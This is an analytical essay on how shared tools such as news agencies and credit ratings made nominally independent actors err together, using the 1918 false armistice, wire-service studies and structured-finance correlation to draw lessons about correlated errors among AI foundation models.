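# How shared infrastructure has made independent actors alike, and what this implies for AI foundation models

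## When are many separate actors really independent?

On 7 November 1918 the president of United Press, an American news agency, cabled from France that Germany had signed an armistice and the First World War was over. The message reached New York in about six minutes, and by early afternoon United Press was sending it to hundreds of subscribing newspapers, according to *Reuters and the False Armistice of 7 November 1918* on The Baron, a website for Reuters veterans. The war did not end until four days later, so newspapers with different owners and editors had given their readers the same false news.

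A group can outperform its members because they make different mistakes. A reader who compares two newspapers can spot an error that appears in only one of them, but an error that appears in both will look more credible. A free press, a competitive banking system and a jury all depend partly on this. Their members are usually *nominally independent*, meaning separate in ownership and in the right to decide, but their decisions may still rest on one shared tool. A shared tool is any service, text, product or method that many actors use to learn, judge or act. American local newspapers, for example, relied heavily on news agencies. In *Newswire*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2024) examined 138 million front-page articles from these papers between 1878 and 1977 and identified about 32 million, nearly a quarter, as copies of agency dispatches.

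The same question now arises for AI. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many organisations then use for many tasks, either directly or after adapting it. Few developers can afford to build the most capable ones, so many AI systems may run on a few similar models and share their faults. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes this risk, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares such a fault to a defective part in many cars or airplanes. The record of older shared tools can help check such comparisons, as well as the hope that spreading AI widely guards against concentrated power.

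### Four ways to become alike

Separate actors become alike by using the same tool, copying one another, obeying the same rule, or facing the same facts. The false armistice includes an example of each.

French newspapers also agreed on 7 November, because none of them printed the armistice story. Paris editors had picked it up and asked to print it, but the censors refused, so every paper was following the same rule. In Britain, where Reuters had put out a similar false report, people copied the news from one another by word of mouth and telephone, and in many places the official warnings never caught up with it. On 11 November American papers agreed again, under the banner headlines described in the Library of Congress' *Reporting the Great War* (2018), this time because the war had ended.

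The American papers that announced peace on 7 November agreed because they relied on the same United Press cable. The best evidence is that an hour after the flash, neither the Associated Press nor William Randolph Hearst's International News had heard anything about a signing, as the East Oregonian (2018) recalled. That paper took the United Press telegram and printed "Huns Quit!" across the top of its front page.

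Two suppliers are independent only if their sources are. Reuters got its bulletin from the American naval authorities in London, not from the United Press cable, so an editor who held both reports would have counted two confirmations. Yet both apparently went back to the same misunderstanding in Paris. According to American army intelligence, officers there had misread a German wireless message that announced a local cease-fire so that negotiators could cross the lines, and thought the war was over.

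Philosophers and statisticians describe this as the problem of common causes. Two people can vote in secret, without influencing each other, and still both be wrong because something else influenced them both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists the usual common causes: shared evidence, concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that the classical jury model treats the truth about guilt as the latest cause that all the votes share. In a courtroom, the jurors also share the same evidence, which can mislead all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independent opinion. Which one applies depends on the network of causes through which people form their views.

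In each historical case, then, copying, common rules and common facts could also explain why the actors were alike. Shared errors help to rule out common facts. Many observers can report the same thing because it is true, but they seldom arrive separately at the same false claim unless something misleading reached them all. Comparing users of the tool with similar actors who lacked it helps to test the other two explanations.

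A shared tool can make actors alike in the information they receive, the judgements they form, or when and how they fail, and any one of these can happen without the others. British editors had the same Reuters bulletin on 7 November but made different judgements about publishing it. Some evening papers released it within minutes, while others withheld it when a warning arrived from the Foreign Office. Most of the papers accepted the bulletin because of the agency's reputation. This is *delegated judgement*, which means adopting a supplier's verdict instead of forming one's own.

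Uniform failure can take much longer to appear. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began to plant timber trees at exact geometric intervals. Timber production rose, the method became the world standard for a century, and then the forests began to die. The political scientist James Scott told this story in *Seeing Like a State*, and *Culture in the Code* (2026) repeats it as a warning about AI. Such a planting is called a monoculture, a word that now also covers any situation in which nearly all actors use the same tool.

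*Homogenization* is a measurable fall in the variety of what a group of actors produces, believes or decides. Anyone who claims it has to say which of these has become less varied. In entries to Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, AI coding assistants appear to have standardised style and small conventions, such as using 42 as the arbitrary starting value for generating random numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that contestants' approaches to the problems stayed diverse, so a study of style and conventions alone would have wrongly suggested that their ideas had converged.

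### The effective number of independent actors

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that different actors make on the same cases, or at the same time, more often than chance would produce. Their average correlation across all pairs of actors, r, is 0 when one actor's mistakes don't help predict another's and 1 when all actors always err together.

From r one can work out how many independent actors a group is worth. Suppose that n actors each estimate some quantity, that each one's error has variance σ², and that each pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average estimate is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m fully independent actors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent actors:

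m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 actors and r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so they count as about 3.3 independent actors. Adding more actors barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r.

| Average error correlation | 10 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
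| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.01 between actors, which few people would notice in practice, makes a group of a hundred equivalent to about fifty independent actors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that dependent sources are also equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones in a wider class of models, and that the upper bound on this number tends to be very low.

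The ceiling assumes that newcomers are as closely tied to the group as its existing members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which sets out the formula and its ceiling, warns against applying the ceiling to groups whose correlations follow a different pattern. A newcomer with a separate tool lowers r, which raises the ceiling, and can therefore be worth more than another thousand users of the old tool.

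Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared simulations from 24 climate models with observations of 35 climate quantities. The models came from research centres around the world, and some shared computer code. Pennell and Reichler removed the error pattern common to all the models, then used two methods related to the formula above to estimate how many independent models the 24 were equivalent to. For the northern hemisphere, the estimate was between 7.5 and 9. With the common pattern left in, one of the methods gave three to four. Models from the same centre were the most alike, but models from different centres were also substantially similar. A twenty-fifth model would have added 1 to 1.5% of new information, compared with about 4% for an independent one.

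These models all simulated the same planet, and some parts of it are harder to simulate than others, so their errors may be correlated only because the same parts are difficult for all of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this kind of explanation with language models. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserved the effect of hard questions but removed every other link between the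 models' errors. The average correlation fell to 0.06. Most of the correlation therefore came from similarities between the models, although the test cannot distinguish the effect of overlapping training data from that of similar design.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known argument for the wisdom of groups in 1785. His jury theorem applies to votes between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the votes are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

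If 101 actors are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answers of a supplier's tool that is right 80% of the time, each actor becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80% because they are all wrong whenever the tool is. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* shows that voters who all follow one signal choose correctly exactly as often as the signal is correct, however many voters there are. Opinion leaders create the same risk, and *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that this kind of dependence can reduce or even reverse the majority's advantage.

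The loss begins long before everyone has adopted the tool. If 21 of the 101 actors use it and the other 80 still judge for themselves, average individual accuracy rises to about 64%, while the majority's accuracy drops to about 86%. Once 51 have adopted it, the majority's answer is always the tool's.

Individual actors have little reason to avoid a shared algorithm, since adopting it makes each of them more accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a model of a hiring market that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan constructed in 2021. In the model, each firm gains by adopting a shared algorithm to rank applicants, but the firms together end up worse off.

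All this assumes that the actors were independent before the tool arrived, and real ones seldom are. Hedden and Raghavan make this objection to much of the case against monoculture. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent, whatever software they use. The effect on the example is large. A formula in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts the effective number m into an approximate probability that the majority is right:

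Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/m))

Here p is individual accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.6 and m = 101, the result is 98%, as before. If the errors of the 101 actors already have a correlation of 0.3, m is 3.3 and the majority is right only about 64% of the time. A shared tool with 80% accuracy would clearly improve on that. The harm a shared tool does therefore depends on how independent the actors were before they adopted it, which a historical study has to measure.

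Two groups with the same r can also perform very differently, a result that *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews. Suppose that two groups each have 101 actors who are right 60% of the time overall, with an r of 0.3 and therefore an effective number of 3.3. In the first group, a common source misleads everybody on one question in six, and on the others the members judge independently and are each right 72% of the time. The majority of this group is right on about 83% of all questions. In the second group, 31% of the questions are so easy that everybody gets them right, and on the rest the members judge independently and are each right only 42% of the time. The majority of this group is right on about 35% of all questions.

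The group with the misleading source resembles the customers of a good supplier. While the source is sound, the group's accuracy is high and its errors show no correlation. The dependence appears when the source fails, so we cannot conclude from a record without failures that the users of a shared tool are independent.

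## Did news agencies make newspapers alike?

American newspapers relied on the same few news agencies every day, and there is much more evidence from ordinary days than from the false armistice. A news agency gathers news, writes each report once and sends the same text, called a dispatch, to every newspaper that subscribes. Journalists call the service a wire, after the telegraph lines that first carried it. Editors at each paper decide which dispatches to print, where to put them, how much to cut and what headline to add. Papers that take the same wire can therefore become alike in the mix of subjects they cover, the particular stories they print, or the wording of those stories, and the evidence is different for each.

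### Why a few agencies supplied so many papers

A report on a war costs about as much to gather for one newspaper as for a thousand, so newspapers have good reason to share the cost. *Network Competition and Exclusive Contracts* (Le, 2024) reconstructs the economics of the American agencies between 1900 and 1945 from their archives, including subscription records, accounts and maps of their telegraph lines. The largest agency, the Associated Press (AP), was a non-profit cooperative. Each member paid its own local costs, a share of the cost of the telegraph circuit it used with other papers, and a contribution to general expenses based on the population around it. In 1926, a newspaper's AP bill was about 0.28% lower for every 1% more papers that used the same bureau. If that relation held throughout, doubling the number of papers at a bureau would have cut each one's bill by about a sixth.

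Each member also had to give the AP the news of its own territory, usually a radius of about 30 miles, so every new member gave the others more to print. Economists call this a network effect. Le estimates that in 1908 readers valued the AP's service about one and a half times as much as that of United Press (UP), the commercial rival that the newspaper owner E. W. Scripps had founded a year earlier. UP had the smaller network but cost more to join. In the early years of the rivalry, a newspaper paid on average $2.26 per inhabitant of its town to subscribe to UP, compared with $0.50 for the AP.

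Both forces favour a single supplier, and most countries have ended up with one national agency, often one that the state owns or subsidises. The United States had three, counting the International News Service, which William Randolph Hearst founded mainly to advance his political views.

Le argues that UP survived its early years because the AP tried to limit competition. Many AP members held "protest rights", which let them object when a local competitor applied to join. Four-fifths of members could vote to override a protest, but this happened only six times. Less than 1% of the AP's markets had two AP papers at the same time, counting a city's morning and evening papers as separate markets. Protest rights were meant to protect members from local rivals, but a paper the AP shut out still needed national and foreign news, and UP would sell it. Almost half of UP's markets already had an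 AP paper when UP arrived, and those markets contained nearly all the people UP reached.

Le modelled newspapers' decisions to open and to subscribe, then simulated a ban on exclusive contracts from 1916. Under the ban, UP had 30% fewer members after four years than with the contracts, and 40% fewer after eight. Its lost revenue passed $1 million in the first four years, more than the highest value UP's board members had put on the whole agency. After eight years the loss was close to $8 million, the value of all Scripps's newspapers. Le concludes that UP would probably have closed. This conclusion depends on a judgement about how long an owner would have kept funding the agency, because UP still grows in the simulation, thanks to the subscribers it already had in 1916.

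The Supreme Court ruled against the AP's exclusive contracts in *Associated Press v. United States* in 1945. It had to weigh the harm to competition between newspapers against the possibility that the contracts had helped other agencies grow, and Le's results suggest that they had. By then UP had nearly caught up with the AP in value to readers, so the ruling was probably much less dangerous to UP than it would have been in 1916.

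The contracts also affected which papers became alike. Competing papers in one city usually had different agencies, so a reader who bought two could check one agency against the other. Papers in different cities often shared an agency, but few readers compared them. Taking both agencies gave a paper some protection, but their coverage overlapped. Le estimates that the two together were worth only about 70% to 80% of the sum of their separate values to readers.

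### How much newspapers reprinted

The 32 million reprints that Silcock and colleagues found on American front pages came from 2.7 million different dispatches, an average of about 12 printings each. Simple text matching misses many copies because local editors often shortened dispatches and old scans are full of errors, so they trained a language model on nearly 123,000 pairs of articles that people had matched by hand. They kept only texts that appeared more than three times, because rarer duplicates usually came from two scans of the same newspaper. Their count therefore omits dispatches that only two or three of the surviving papers printed, and it can't include papers that nobody preserved. The 9,530 dispatches that mention President Eisenhower, who appears more often than anyone else, averaged about 34 printings each, well above the overall average.

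Front pages carry the biggest national and foreign stories, so they may overstate how much of a whole newspaper came from the agencies. *Southern Newswires* (McRae, 2025) examined every page of newspapers from the American South between 1960 and 1975. Of 57.5 million articles, 9.6 million, or about 17%, came from the AP, United Press International (UP's successor) or a smaller service, the Newspaper Enterprise Association. More than three-quarters of these came from the AP. The agencies' share rose above 18% in the mid-1960s and fell to about 12% in the early 1970s.

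These totals show how much agency copy newspapers printed, but not whether they printed the same copy. A dispatch that appeared on twelve front pages was missing from many others.

### The same mix, but different stories

In 1949 David Manning White studied how one editor at a Midwestern newspaper, whom he called "Mr. Gates", chose stories from the wire. White found the choices highly personal. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw later sorted the stories into seven subjects, such as crime and politics, and ranked the subjects by number of stories. The editor's ranking resembled the wire's, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 means identical rankings. A second study of the same editor, 17 years later, gave 0.80. The editor seemed to judge each story independently while reproducing the agency's mix of subjects.

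Other editors did the same. David Gold and Jerry Simmons studied 24 daily papers in Iowa that relied on a single AP wire for all their state, national and foreign news. They ranked 13 subjects by the share of space each received in each paper and on the wire. The rankings agreed closely, scoring 0.915 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

One explanation is that editors took the wire's proportions as a guide to how much of each subject to print. Another is that editors at agencies and newspapers had learned the same trade and valued the same kinds of news, so they would have agreed even without the wire. Ordinary dispatches can't distinguish between these explanations, so Whitney and Becker invented some unusual ones for *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*.

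In May 1979 their students visited 46 of the 52 editors whose job included choosing wire news at newspapers and television stations in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio. Of these, 29 worked for newspapers and 17 for television. Each editor received 98 cards carrying the opening paragraphs of news stories and picked 21, about as many wire stories as the largest local paper ran in a day. The editor then did the same with a second set of 98. One set had the proportions that "Mr. Gates" had received from the wire, with few labour stories and many international ones. The other had 14 stories on each of the seven subjects. Five journalism teachers and staff with editing experience rated all the stories beforehand, so that each subject was about equally newsworthy in both sets. About half the editors saw the set with Mr. Gates's proportions first.

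| Subject | Usual set (%) | Editors' choices (%) | Balanced set (%) | Editors' choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 5.1 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Accidents and disasters | 7.1 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 20.7 |
| Crime and vice | 11.2 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 16.0 |
| Human interest | 14.3 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| National | 16.3 | 19.8 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| Political | 21.4 | 21.7 | 14.3 | 9.7 |
| International | 24.5 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 8.7 |

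When the editors chose from the usual set, their choices followed the wire's proportions, with a correlation of 0.71 across the seven subjects. International news was the exception, and without it the correlation was 0.97. The editors didn't recreate the usual proportions from the balanced set, as they should have if they had simply shared the agencies' values. The correlation between their choices from that set and the usual proportions was −0.41, which is not distinguishable from zero with only seven subjects. Whitney and Becker concluded that the editors had largely accepted the agencies' proportions without judging them.

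An editor who picked 21 cards at random from the usual set would also, on average, have reproduced its proportions, so the 0.71 doesn't by itself show that the editors were following a cue. The change in their preferences is better evidence. Given a balanced set, they chose many accident stories and few political ones, but both preferences almost vanished with the usual set. This fits Whitney and Becker's interpretation, although the two sets contained different stories, which may explain some of the difference.

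Which explanation is right hardly matters to the newspapers' readers, who get the same mix of news either way. It does matter to whether editors delegated their judgement. An editor who accepts the agency's view of how much politics a paper needs has delegated a decision, while one who picks good stories from whatever arrives has only chosen from a narrower range.

Guido Stempel had found much less uniformity in 1959. Only eight of the 764 wire stories in his study ran in all six of the small Michigan dailies he examined, and the papers' overall agreement was 31%. Whitney and Becker also describe Stempel's 1964 study of 21 big-city papers, which helps to reconcile the results. The AP sent far more stories than any paper could print, and on average these papers ran 22% of those on its main afternoon wire, with a range from 11% at a New York paper to 34% at one in Rochester. They used almost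 the same fraction of stories from each place: 22% of those from Washington, 20% of those from the rest of the country and 24% of those from abroad. Their selection therefore roughly preserved the wire's mix of Washington, other domestic and foreign news.

So the papers became alike in their mix of news, while the stories themselves varied a good deal. Papers agreed more on the stories that the agencies promoted most. At the start of each news day, the agencies sent out a "budget", a list of about ten national stories that they expected to be the biggest. Breed's *Newspaper 'Opinion Leaders' and Processes of Standardization* (1955) reported that every editor asked about the budget looked at it daily, and that some planned their pages from it before seeing the stories. At the AP, one editor and two assistants, each covering a shift, drew up the national list. Local editors seldom changed the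 wording of a dispatch and mostly cut it from the bottom. By the 1950s, many papers received dispatches as coded tape that drove the typesetting machine, which made changes more work.

An error in a story at the top of the budget could therefore reach nearly all the papers in the same words, as the false armistice did, while an error in a minor dispatch would have reached only the papers that chose it. So an average agreement of 31% is a poor measure of how independent newspapers were on the most important stories.

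### Less variety and less partisanship

Uniformity was sometimes an improvement. Nineteenth-century American newspapers often supported a party openly, in their news as well as their editorials. Agencies sold to papers on both sides, so they had reason to write copy that either side could print. In *News Bias and the Telegraph*, Shaw (1967) looked for the effect of this in Wisconsin. He sampled the state's English-language daily papers in October of each presidential election year from 1852 to 1916 and read 1,097 campaign stories. He counted a story as biased if its value judgements left a modern reader with a positive or negative feeling about a candidate. Two other people coded some of the stories, and their judgements closely matched his.

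The sampled issues carried no wire stories about the campaigns in 1852 or 1856. Wire stories made up 47.4% of campaign stories in 1880 and 88.5% in 1884, while biased stories fell from 42.1% to 3.3% of the total. Between 1880 and 1884, the telegraph network expanded quickly and newsprint became cheaper, so papers had more pages to fill and more money to spend on wire stories.

Much of this change came from newspapers replacing other stories with wire stories. From 1852 to 1880, 23.2% of wire stories were biased, compared with 53.0% of other stories. If both rates had stayed the same, the shift towards wire copy would have cut the overall share of biased stories from about 48% to about 28%. From 1884 to 1916 the share was even lower, about 7%, because both kinds of story also became less biased. The rate for wire stories fell to 1.4%. Shaw's coders looked for bias that the papers themselves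 had added, for example by putting a partisan paragraph at the top, so this fall means that editors had largely stopped adding it. The rate for other stories fell to 34.7%. Shaw suggested that local reporters might have learned to imitate the wire style, but thought this needed a separate study.

The figures show that the two changes came at the same time, and that within each period wire stories were less partisan than local ones, but not that the wire caused the whole decline. Growing cities with more advertising gave publishers an incentive to appeal to readers of both parties, and so a reason both to buy more wire copy and to write fairer local stories. The fall in bias among stories that had nothing to do with the wire could come from imitation, as Shaw suggested, or from a common cause such as this incentive. To tell which, we would need to compare papers that took the wire with similar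 papers that didn't, but Shaw's averages combine all the papers in an election year.

Some of the variety that Wisconsin readers lost was partisan distortion. When two papers slanted the same event in opposite directions, a reader needed both to learn what had happened. Whether the change helped readers overall depends on what the neutral dispatches left out, which Shaw didn't measure.

### Papers that copied one another

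Newspapers can also become alike by reading each other. Breed interviewed about 120 newspapermen and found that staff read about five newspapers a day and editors about seven. No editor flatly denied checking how other papers treated the news, though many quickly added that they didn't copy. Influence ran from larger papers to smaller ones. In Iowa, a weekly's editor would look to the nearest daily, and that daily's editors would look to the *Des Moines Register*. The *Register*'s editors read the Chicago, Minneapolis and St. Louis papers, and nearly everybody read the *New York Times*.

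Breed thought that small papers had good reasons to do this. Journalism had no tested rules for judging which story was more important, and small papers had too few staff to examine every dispatch. An editor whose choices were questioned could point out that New York had made the same ones.

News agencies did not make newspapers completely alike. A big local story usually beat a national one, and rivals in the same city sometimes played down stories that a competitor had found first. In Trenton, New Jersey, one paper put a federal grant of about $700,000 for slum clearance on its front page in several issues. The other, which hadn't found the story first, gave it a few lines at the bottom of its weekly council report.

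Copying complicates the case against the agencies because it would make newspapers alike even if they all had different suppliers. For this reason, Breed expected newspapers to remain alike even with more competition and more diverse ownership. In practice, the effects of copying and shared suppliers were hard to separate because the agencies helped editors copy. The *New York Times* syndicate told its clients each night which stories would be on the front pages of the *Times* and the *Herald Tribune*, and wire services sometimes sent similar notes about other big papers.

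Breed admitted that interviews couldn't prove the pattern. He proposed comparing a large paper's front page with those of smaller papers nearby, watching for moments when the large paper changed its choices, and using distant papers as a control. Digital text has since made it easier to trace who copied whom. Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud studied how French news sites reprinted copy from Agence France-Presse and Reuters in 2013. They grouped articles by event, then looked for text that had appeared elsewhere in an earlier article on the same event. The order of publication shows the direction of copying, which can't be learned by simply comparing two front pages.

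### One change of wording at the AP

In April 2013 the AP stopped using the term "illegal immigrant", which it had until then recommended. Some newspapers relied on AP copy far more than others. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used this difference and the timing of the change to separate the agency's effect from everything else that was changing at the time.

Djourelova first checked how the AP's dispatches had changed. *The power of word choice* (American Economic Association, 2023) reports that the term almost vanished from them, mostly because writers stopped mentioning legal status directly. The amount of immigration coverage stayed the same, as did its tone and political slant in other respects. The dispatches that subscribers received before and after the ban therefore differed mainly in this one term.

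Djourelova then measured how much each outlet had relied on the AP for immigration coverage before the ban, and compared the change in language at outlets that had relied on it more with the change at those that had relied on it less. A decline that affected all outlets equally would cancel out. An article counted as AP copy if it credited the agency, or if more than half of its headline and first paragraph matched an AP dispatch from the previous day. Same-day dispatches didn't count, because the AP also redistributes its members' stories and might have taken the text from the outlet. This method was a simplified version of the one from France.

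The AP's ban on "illegal immigrant" also reduced the term's use in outlets that ran AP copy. Before the ban, the term appeared in about a quarter of articles that mentioned immigrants. Among 2,385 print and online outlets, those with above-median reliance on the AP reduced that share by about 7 percentage points more than the rest. *Media persuasion through slanted language*, an early draft (Djourelova, 2020), put the relative fall at 28%. The estimate hardly changed when Djourelova measured reliance on the AP two to three years before the ban, so it doesn't depend on what outlets did in the months just before the ban.

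In daily print newspapers, about 96% of the fall came from articles copied from the AP, and the change in the papers' own articles was too small to distinguish from zero. Across all outlets, including websites, copied articles accounted for about three-quarters of the fall. So most editors had kept printing AP dispatches, which had changed, but hadn't adopted the AP's rule for their own reporters.

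This is especially clear among politically conservative papers. In the quarter of papers with the most right-leaning language, the term became much rarer in AP copy, but its use in their own articles did not change significantly. Papers with the most left-leaning language used the term less in both, although the evidence for their own articles is weaker. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a columnist at the *Citizen-Times* of Asheville, North Carolina, used "undocumented immigrants" in the same week that an editorial in the paper used "illegal immigrants". Gannett, which owned the paper, left such choices to its local editors.

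Readers often couldn't tell that the words came from the AP. Even among articles whose opening was almost identical to an AP dispatch, fewer than 60% credited the agency. Like the British editor with two reports of the armistice, a reader who found the same phrase in several papers might think each paper had chosen it independently.

Djourelova tested whether the change affected opinion by comparing answers to a large election survey across counties whose local newspapers relied on the AP to different degrees. After the ban, support for increasing border security fell by 0.8 percentage points more for each standard deviation of extra reliance, a small effect equal to roughly 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The shift was concentrated among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants. Views on healthcare and gay marriage didn't move in the same way. Counties whose papers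 relied on Reuters, which changed its language only in 2014 and more gradually, showed no such shift.

The most serious rival explanation is that other newsrooms were also reconsidering the term. Pew Research Center's *'Illegal,' 'undocumented,' 'unauthorized'* (2013) described a wider shift in the language of news coverage, and the *New York Times* changed its own policy that same April without banning the term. If smaller papers had been following the *Times*, as Breed's editors did, the articles they wrote themselves should have changed too, but in daily papers these barely did. AP-reliant papers may have served communities whose opinions were already changing faster, but that explanation would also have to account for why the change in language appeared almost entirely in AP copy.

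The effect may have gone beyond the newspapers' readers. *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes* (Firsin, 2026) found that attitudes to immigration also improved in areas with many Facebook connections to the places most affected by the ban, probably because people in those places had changed their minds first. If so, the ban also affected some of the places Djourelova used for comparison, and the 0.8-point estimate is too low.

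A decision at one agency changed the language of many nominally independent newspapers, including some whose own writers kept the old term. This evidence is much stronger than the Wisconsin study's because there is a clear date, a measure of how much each outlet used the shared tool, and outlets that hardly used it. But it concerns a single phrase, which is easier to change unnoticed than a newspaper's view of what matters.

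### Recent dependence

Djourelova's data also give a rough idea of how much newspapers have relied on the AP more recently. From 2009 to 2017, AP copy made up an average of about 4% of the articles mentioning immigrants in daily print papers, and about 2% across all outlets. Dependence was very uneven. More than half of the daily papers had no detectable AP copy on the subject before the ban. In the most reliant quarter of the daily papers that used AP copy, it accounted for about 13% to 85% of such articles. These figures miss dispatches that editors rewrote and text below the first paragraph, and they cover one subject and one agency, so they can't be compared directly with the 17% that McRae found for whole newspapers in the South in the 1960s and 1970s.

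The 1945 case still comes up when American lawyers discuss the news business. *Rapporteurs Report AAI 27th Annual Policy Conference* (Wagner, 2026) cites it in an account of a panel on journalism and competition. But antitrust concern has moved from agencies to owners. *News sector emerges as growing US antitrust concern* (Kowarski and Fortes, 2026) reports that a court, in an order against the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna, accepted that "story homogenization" can be a harm under competition law, as can newsroom layoffs and reduced output. Stations with the same owner aren't independent even in name, so their stories can become alike without a shared supplier.

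## Why did investors who relied on credit ratings lose money together?

Banks, insurers and pension funds could not ignore credit ratings as easily as newspaper editors could leave out an agency dispatch they distrusted, because American regulators had written ratings into the rules on what these institutions could own and how much capital they had to hold against losses. When the ratings of mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, institutions in New York, Zurich, Tokyo and Melbourne lost money on the same kind of asset at about the same time.

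A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, expressed as a grade. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch reserve AAA for debt they consider almost riskless. The grades below it are AA, A, BBB and so on down to C, with plus and minus signs marking finer steps, or notches. Debt rated BBB− or higher is "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative. Moody's, the other large agency, uses a similar scale. Investors originally paid for these opinions by buying the agencies' manuals, but since the early 1970s the agencies have mainly charged the issuer, the company or bank selling the debt.

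### How an opinion became a requirement

In 1936 US federal regulators barred banks from buying securities that the published rating manuals classed as "speculative". State regulators later used ratings to set how much capital insurers needed, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses before customers bear them. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission did the same for brokerage firms. It then had to decide whose ratings would count, so it created a category of officially recognised agencies, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that financial regulation put these three at the centre of the bond market, so any mistakes they made were almost certain to do serious damage.

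Insurance rules tied capital requirements closely to ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate insurance regulation, sorts bonds into six risk classes, and until 2009 a bond's rating determined its class. A life insurer that held $100 of a bond rated B needed $10 of capital against it, even if its own analysts thought the bond perfectly safe.

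A rating therefore gave investors both information and permission to buy. An investor could profit from a rating without believing it, whereas a newspaper had little reason to print a dispatch its editor thought false.

### One estimate behind thousands of securities

In the 2000s the agencies' business shifted towards structured finance, in which a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the repayments. These claims, called tranches, are ranked by the order in which they take losses. When borrowers default, holders of the senior tranche lose nothing until the junior tranche is gone.

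Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the risks with a pool of two loans. Each has a 10% chance of default, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The junior tranche loses if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche loses only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the risk to the senior tranche is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If they have a correlation r, it is

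p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is the default probability of each loan. With r = 0.3 this gives 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%. If the loans always default together, the senior tranche is as risky as a single loan, at 10%.

The table extends the example. Its last column compares the senior tranche with Fitch's estimates of how often corporate bonds of each grade default within ten years. The comparison treats the 10% as a ten-year probability.

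| Correlation between defaults | Risk to senior tranche | Risk to junior tranche | Nearest grade for senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% | AA |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% | A |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% | BBB |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 13.6% | BBB− |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | BB+ |

The two risks always add up to 20%, because the correlation doesn't change how much the borrowers fail to repay on average. It only moves losses from one tranche to the other. An agency that assumes independence when the true correlation is 0.3 makes the senior tranche look almost four times safer than it is. This correlation is between borrowers, while the one in the formula for the effective number of independent actors is between the actors' errors. In structured finance, misjudging the correlation between borrowers made investors' errors correlated, because every investor who relied on the rating made the same mistake.

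Banks then repeated the process. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a set of tranches on a pool of debts, and many CDO pools consisted of the riskier tranches of earlier pools. In the example, the junior tranche has a 19% chance of losing its money. If a bank combines it with the junior tranche of another two-loan pool and issues new tranches, the new senior tranche loses money only if both old ones do. If the two pools are independent, that risk is 19% × 19%, or 3.6%. The new senior tranche looks safer than an ordinary loan, even though both of the claims behind it are much riskier than one. All of the added safety comes from the assumption that the pools are independent.

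Coval and colleagues simulated the same process on a more realistic scale. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years, and assumed a default correlation of 0.2 within pools and zero between them. The senior tranche of each pool took only losses above 12% of the pool and earned a AAA rating. The middle tranche, which took losses between 6% and 12%, earned BBB−. When they combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it into tranches again, the new middle tranche also earned AAA.

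They then changed the assumptions. When the bonds' default probability was 7.5% instead of 5%, the bonds fell only from BB+ to BB−, but the new middle tranche fell from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, the new middle tranche lost half of its expected payoff and fell off the rating scale. Keeping the default probability at 5% but raising the correlation within pools from 0.2 to 0.6 cut its expected payoff by a quarter. The original senior tranches were much less sensitive. A default probability of 10% lowered their rating to A+ but reduced their expected payoff by only 0.01%. The fragile securities were mainly those banks had built from other tranches, and the simulation probably understates their fragility because it treats the 40 pools as independent, whereas a national fall in house prices would hit all of them at once.

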